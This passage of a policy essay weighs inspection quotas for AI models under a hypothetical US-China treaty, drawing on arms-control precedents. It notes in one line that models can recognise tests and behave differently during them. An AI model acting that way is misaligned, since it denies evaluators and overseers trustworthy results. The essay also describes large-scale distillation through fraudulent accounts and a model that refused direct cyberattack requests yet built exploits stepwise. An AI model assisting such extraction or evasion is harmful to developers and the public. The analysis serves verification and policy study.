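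Session length should depend on total training compute instead of the number of models. Merging entries does not change the total, so in the table A would still owe 187 days after merging its list, and B would gain no days by merging its own. But the host supplies the compute figure and could understate it, whereas the INF parties measured each other's missiles. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a method a little closer to the INF measurements, in which inspectors would visit only the largest clusters of AI chips and check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. This could make a false compute figure riskier, but only if both states had accepted the monitoring equipment.

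A list can also contain models that need no inspection, because anyone can download a model with published weights. Beijing promotes open-source AI around the world. If two of B's four models had published weights, A would waste two first sessions on them. The treaty could waive those sessions but still count the models when it measures the size of B's programme. B would then host 12 sessions instead of 14, and publishing a model would not put it at a disadvantage. A's ten yearly sessions would probably all go to the two unpublished models. B might dislike this, but A knows least about those models.

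### Leaving a model off the list

Under-declaring reduces the number of sessions only slightly. If A hides one of its 12 models, it hosts 21 sessions instead of 22, and B's evaluators lose about nine of their 187 days. A state would hide a model mainly to keep it secret. Changing Q would not remove that motive, and raising Q might strengthen it, since a declared model would face more visits.

The CFE Treaty allowed challenge inspections of undeclared sites, and the clause could let each side use two of its ten yearly sessions in the same way. The visitors would name a data centre instead of a model and ask the host to account for the work done there. If A had 20 large data centres and B chose two at random each year, B would have a 27 per cent chance of visiting a particular one within three years (1 − (18/20)³ ≈ 0.27). Even at the right data centre, the visitors might find nothing because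 the host could have moved the model before they arrived. Challenge sessions are therefore a weak check, though good intelligence about where to go would improve the odds.

Outside auditors may be more useful, at least in the United States. The American companies that signed an accord on AI with the Trump administration, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor working inside a company could also certify that its list of models was complete. Beijing would have little reason to trust a firm that an American developer had chosen and paid, but the certificate would still make cheating harder because more people would have to take part in the lie. For the exchange to be fair, Chinese companies would need auditors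 with similar access.

The treaty could also penalize hiding a model. A side that proved the other had done so could get three extra sessions a year for the next two years. Proof would often come from the hidden model's effects, for example when a company released a product far better than anything on its country's list. But a rival would most fear a model that a state kept for its own military or intelligence services, which would produce fewer such signs.

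Negotiators can look for loopholes before there is a treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends red-teaming exercises, in which one group tries to evade the checks and others learn from its attempts. Two friendly governments could test this clause that way for a year, with one trying to hide a model from the other.

### When the lead changes

The INF Treaty could use fixed numbers because both arsenals were going to zero. AI programmes can grow at very different speeds, so a treaty that named the United States as the larger party might be out of date within a year or two. The clause therefore does not specify which party is larger. If A and B each declared eight new models in a later year and their programmes were equal in size, each would host 18 sessions of the same length. If B then declared twelve and A eight, and their total compute were in the same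 ratio, B would host 22 sessions to A's 18, and B's yearly sessions would last about 1.26 times as long as A's.

This symmetry should make the clause easier to accept for a government that is unsure whether it will stay ahead, but not for one that feels sure. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in its own AI chips. If the rest of the administration agrees, Washington would expect to be the larger host throughout the treaty.

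The number of models can also be a poor guide to who is ahead. A state might have the world's two best models while its rival lists a dozen mediocre ones. The rival would then host more first sessions, and the clause would protect the side whose models most needed examining. Total training compute would probably correct the length of sessions, since the best models tend to take more compute to train. The rival would still host more first sessions, which negotiators could address by giving models above a second, higher compute threshold two first sessions instead of one.

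An AI developer could also exploit the date of a count by delaying the end of a training run until after it, much as the Soviet army moved weapons east before the signing of the CFE Treaty. The clause limits the benefit of such a delay, because each new model gets a first session whenever it appears. Only the length of the yearly sessions would wait for an annual calculation. For the first list, the two sides could use data from a date before the signing, as the INF parties did.

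Retired models need a rule too, or a state could shorten its list by announcing that it had retired half its models. Former missile bases stayed open to INF inspectors for thirteen years. Retired models should stay on the list as long as the owner keeps the weights, because a company can bring them back into service in minutes.

The formula would work poorly if one party had a very large lead. If A's programme were ten times the size of B's, its sessions would last 3.7 times as long, and ten of them would take about 370 working days. A would probably leave the treaty rather than agree to that. Capping the ratio of session lengths at two would prevent this without changing the worked case, where the ratio is just under two. But B's coverage would then become thinner as A pulled further ahead, which is when B would have most reason to want more.

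## Where the comparison with missiles and overflights fails

The quota formula comes from two treaties about weapons and land. Unlike a missile base, an AI model can be copied in an afternoon, and inspecting one can help the inspector build its own, whereas a photograph of a missile did not help anyone build a missile. AI models also differ in several other ways. Some of these differences would hardly matter if the two governments only wanted to reassure each other, but could make the formula fail if they wanted to enforce a ban.

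### Counting what can be copied

INF sites were fixed, and the treaty forbade new ones. But a company can copy a model in minutes, retrain the copy, rename it and use it internally without announcing it.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. They found that the models were widespread but that much of their use was hard to track, because a company can download a model once, adapt it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees had company documents and classified briefings from their own government, much more than foreign inspectors in a rival country would have.

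But a treaty would need less than the committees wanted. It would need a list of the models each country's developers had trained, not of every copy in use. If all copies from one training run count as one model, the remaining worry is an undeclared training run, which satellites would not help detect.

The best reply is that inspectors can count computers instead. Training the strongest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and use a lot of power. Two of the three goals that Scher and Thiergart examine concern hardware. One is to find it, and another is to check that known hardware is not being used for a large training run. The third is to check that a model's evaluation results are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows a distinction from nuclear inspection between a correct declaration, whose entries are accurate, and a complete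 one, which leaves nothing out. Access sessions test whether a list of models is correct, and counting hardware comes closest to testing whether it is complete.

The count would have to cover other countries too. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese developers still train their leading models largely on foreign chips accessed through offshore partners. People at the conference described chips from Huawei, China's main supplier, as about two generations behind. An inspector who counted only the chips in China would miss much of the programme, so the countries hosting the data centres would have to consent to inspections, as the countries hosting missiles did for the INF treaty in 1987.

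Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that Beijing objected. If the restrictions work, more Chinese training will move to China, where a bilateral treaty could cover it.

Even a full count of the hardware would reveal only what it could do, not what anyone had trained on it. Finding that out would take challenge inspections at data centres, which governments may be reluctant to use. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such inspections, but no member had carried one out by 2021. A cryptographic proof could in principle confirm what a chip had computed without revealing the computation, but existing methods expose the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret.

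### What a working model gives away

INF inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles and went home with a signed report. Evaluators in an access session would use a working model, and its answers can help them build their own models.

In this technique, called *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the best answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It is controversial when the strong model belongs to a competitor who has forbidden it.

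Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an article in The Straits Times. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An evaluator who sent 500 questions a day would collect 5,000 answers in a ten-day session.

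Commercial distillation is much larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models through over 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or some 670 per account. OpenAI told a House committee in the same month that Chinese developers had moved on to processes that combine several training methods, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

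In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies that they said had taken billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since late 2024, probably with Beijing's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The Chinese commerce ministry denied this and said the United States had itself "extensively distilled Chinese models" (quoted in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*).

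The Chinese papers are the strongest evidence that distillation happens, because the researchers described their own work. The accusations are weaker evidence of its scale, since they come from competitors and from a government that is restricting Chinese access to chips. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek, one of the six companies, used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, about seven months before GPT-5. The list can be right only if it includes later versions of DeepSeek's models. Still, two companies and three agencies describe much the same practice, and the Chinese officials who discussed it with American regulators in July defended it as a standard technique.

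A thorough evaluation could easily look like distillation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test in which Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, attacked a simulated company network ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. That allows up to a billion tokens for one test of one model, while the six companies are said to have taken billions over nearly two years. The comparison is rough, because a model rereads much of its own earlier work at each step. But a record of a strong model breaking into a network would be excellent material for teaching another model to do it.

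Developers' defences against distillation could spoil an evaluation. The agencies advise developers to watch for accounts that run day and night or reach their maximum use at once, and to alter the answers that suspicious accounts receive. Developers can also switch these accounts to a weaker model without telling the users, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The treaty would have to forbid hosts from doing this during a session, because the visitors would be testing a weaker model than the one on the list. Visitors could check by sending the same questions through ordinary accounts, but only if the model was on public sale.

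One reply is that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computers, as Reuters reports. The American agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Yet when the two testing bodies had K3 try to exploit 41 known software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result. The strongest models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap, but weaker computers could explain it equally well.

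That reassurance lasted only until September, when an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, could write complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The House committees point out that five months earlier Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

A better reply is to limit what visitors take home to scores and agreed extracts. The session could take place on the host's computers, and both sides could seal the full record afterwards, as Open Skies crews sealed their film. Visitors would remember some methods, but nobody can memorise thousands of complete answers. However, analysts at home could not go back to the record to answer new questions.

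The treaty could also ban both sides from training on session outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict this in their terms of service, and in July Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, although they promised nothing specific. The ban would be hard to verify, so sealing the record should come first.

Neither measure fixes the formula's rule on session length, which gives visitors more time in the programme with more training compute. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, reduces the compute a developer needs. With a size exponent of 0.57, if B halved its training compute by distilling A's models, A would have to give B's evaluators sessions about 1.5 times as long (2^0.57 ≈ 1.48). A cap on session length limits this effect, but equal lengths would remove it.

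### Evaluators of unequal skill

An AI treaty could limit the number of questions per session, much as Open Skies capped camera resolution, but a better evaluator would still learn more from each answer.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it was only about two months behind, largely because the tests were different. On a well-known public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. The unpublished test may be harder, but developers cannot have trained a model on questions they have never seen. An evaluator with only public tests would probably have thought the two models much closer than they were.

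How inspectors question a model matters as much as what they ask. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most requests that openly asked for help with a cyberattack, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI had it build an exploit step by step. A foreign team that only asked dangerous questions would have reported that the model's safeguards worked.

CAISI can also compare a new model with many others. It assumes that model i solves task j with probability

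p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

where θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j is the difficulty of the task. The more tasks and models CAISI has results for, the better it can estimate both. For the DeepSeek evaluation it used 16 sets of tests and 35 models, and the result was an ability score of 800 for V4 Pro and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. A difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro had an even chance on some task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. Evaluators who had tested only a few models could report how many tasks a new one solved, but they would have trouble saying how good that was.

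The depth of access also changes the findings. To measure what American models could do at their best, CAISI used versions that the public cannot get, without some of the safeguards that block dangerous requests. A Chinese team that could test only the public versions would partly be measuring the safeguards.

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on one set of 41 tasks and is less certain than their estimates for other models. For GLM-5.2, by contrast, CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and could use nine sets of tests in four fields. Even then it needed advice from the developer, Z.ai, because the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had written. These were preliminary tests by one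 pair of institutes, but they suggest that inspectors who could only prompt a model would get less certain results, however skilled they were.

Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes every evaluator's results less reliable.

The nearest equivalent to the commercial sensors of Open Skies would be common testing software, which already exists. CAISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, a program from its British counterpart. Sharing the questions would be a mistake, because a camera works just as well when everyone owns one but a test does not. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that built a chemistry test with CAISI, argues that governments need tests of their own because models learn the widely distributed ones. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes him. (The initials changed this autumn, when the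 centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

It is hard to tell from outside whether Chinese government evaluators trail the American ones, or by how much. If B's evaluators are weaker, the longer sessions the formula gives them would partly compensate. This is a better argument for unequal session lengths than the relative size of the two programmes, but a government is unlikely to ask for more time on the grounds that its experts are worse.

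### The pace of new models

The INF Treaty's inspection schedule ran for thirteen years, but the strongest AI models change within weeks or months. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 at its launch outranked a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been among the leaders "just weeks ago".

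The ranking of models changed quickly within China too. Between November 2025 and July 2026, American evaluators found four different models at or near the top of the Chinese field: Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, CAISI needed at least three weeks to report on it, and Z.ai had replaced it with GLM-5.3 by August. UK AISI and CAISI published their report on Kimi K3 only a week after its release, but it covered far fewer tests.

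A treaty would add delays. If a state had 30 days to declare a new model, the visitors spent a week on it and their analysts took three weeks, the report would arrive about two months after training ended, and K3 fell six places in that time.

However, a model does not become less dangerous when it falls in rank. K3 could do exactly as much in September as in July. But the visitors can no longer be sure they have seen the other side's best model. Under the formula, they get a first session with each new model, which partly solves this problem.

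The yearly quota should not fall in steps as the INF quota did, because the number of models would grow every year. An agreement lasting two or three years would also be safer than one lasting thirteen, because negotiators would have less reason to fight over the numbers if they knew they could revise them soon.

### Private owners and published weights

Most leading models belong to companies. Hercules, which owned the plant at Magna, was also a private company, but it made missile motors for the American government, so Washington had a good deal of influence over it. AI developers, by contrast, sell to the public and compete with the visiting country's companies.

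Z.ai, for example, has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026, and by July its shares were worth about $65 billion. Its investors would care about the results of an American evaluation. They would also have some reason to distrust them, because NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, published the first evaluation of DeepSeek's models with a comment from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." China could likewise use its evaluators to promote its own industry. An AI treaty should limit its reports to facts, as the INF Treaty did, and keep the results confidential between the two governments.

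Testing published weights differs even more from the treaties' inspections. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running their published weights on its own servers. It did not need China's permission, and no quota limited how long it could test. It had already evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that November, it reported. Counting K3, it has examined Chinese models at least five times in about ten months. Chinese evaluators cannot download the strongest American models. They can buy access to the public versions, sometimes through proxies that hide their location, but they can only send prompts.

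The sessions would therefore start from an unequal position. The United States already has full access to many of China's best models, and China got nothing in exchange. The formula gives China some credit for this by waiving first sessions with published models, but Beijing could fairly ask for more. Washington would reply that China published the weights for its own reasons, including to attract customers. Both points are sound, so the two sides would have to bargain over the credit.

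Treaty sessions are still needed when weights are published. CAISI notes that the online services of Z.ai and DeepSeek could give different results from the copies it ran itself. The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave and how secure they are. Above all, a state will not publish a model it has built for its armed forces.

China may also stop publishing its best models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to release basic models freely, review stronger ones for security and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* cites a Reuters report of similar plans, though Reuters could not learn how the curbs would work. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that people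 have predicted such a change since January 2025 and the open releases have continued. Chinese developers at the Shanghai conference also said the government had not pressured them to close their models.

The United States now has little reason to make concessions in exchange for inspection sessions with Chinese models that it can download. If Beijing restricted downloads, the United States would lose this access, which would make a treaty more valuable to it and give China something to bargain with.

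### Reassurance or a ban

The agreements between Washington and Beijing so far are closer to Open Skies than to the INF Treaty's ban. Neither September's AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) nor the greater cooperation promised in the Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks limits what either country may build. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

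Evaluators with access to models could not verify the one substantive pledge that Bessent reported, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They could test how a model responds to the tasks they give it, but the tests would not show whether commanders use the model for advice or let it fire weapons without human involvement.

A limit on dangerous abilities would suit access sessions better. Suppose both governments promised not to release any model that helps strangers break into computer networks. Evaluators could test models for this ability directly, as CAISI did with its ten exploit tasks. But anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and the House committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. The promise would therefore have to ban publishing the weights of such models, even with safeguards. Any breach would then be public, so neither government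 would need a session to discover it.

A ban on building such models would be the nearest equivalent to the INF Treaty, but access sessions would be least adequate for verifying a ban. A party that broke the ban would not declare the banned model, so visitors could examine every declared model without finding the violation.

So sessions would now serve mainly to build confidence, which makes Open Skies a more useful comparison than the INF Treaty. An equal yearly quota also suits that purpose, because neither side would be trying to catch a violation. But building confidence requires some trust that the visitors have not come to copy, and the accusations of distillation have left little of that trust.

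### Which failures do the most damage

The order depends on the purpose. In the table, 1 is the most damaging.

| Failure | Part of the formula it damages | For building confidence | For checking a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss through answers | Longer sessions in the larger programme | 1 | 2 |
| Unequal skill | Counting a day as worth the same to both sides | 2 | 4 |
| Private owners and published weights | First sessions with each model | 3 | 5 |
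| New models | The fixed yearly quota | 4 | 3 |
| Counting | The declared list | 5 | 1 |

Loss matters most for building confidence because it could stop the stronger side from signing. Sealed records would reduce it considerably, and sessions of equal length would stop the formula from rewarding distillation. With equal sessions, the side with fewer models would lose the extra days meant to make up for the other side's larger programme, but it would still have more first sessions than its rival.

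If one side's evaluators are more skilled, the exchange is less fair than equal quotas make it look, but each side would still learn something, and the stronger side would have no reason to object. Published weights make some sessions redundant, but the others would still be useful. The pace of new models is the easiest problem to fix, with a short agreement and a quota that does not fall. An incomplete list of models would matter least, because a government that saw ten of its rival's twelve models would still know more than before.

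The incomplete list would make a ban unworkable. The two governments would have to agree on how to count chips, including those in other countries, before it was worth discussing the number of sessions. The second most serious problem would be the loss of secrets, because a ban requires deep and repeated testing, which reveals the most. The third would be the pace of new models, because a violation could appear and spread between two visits.
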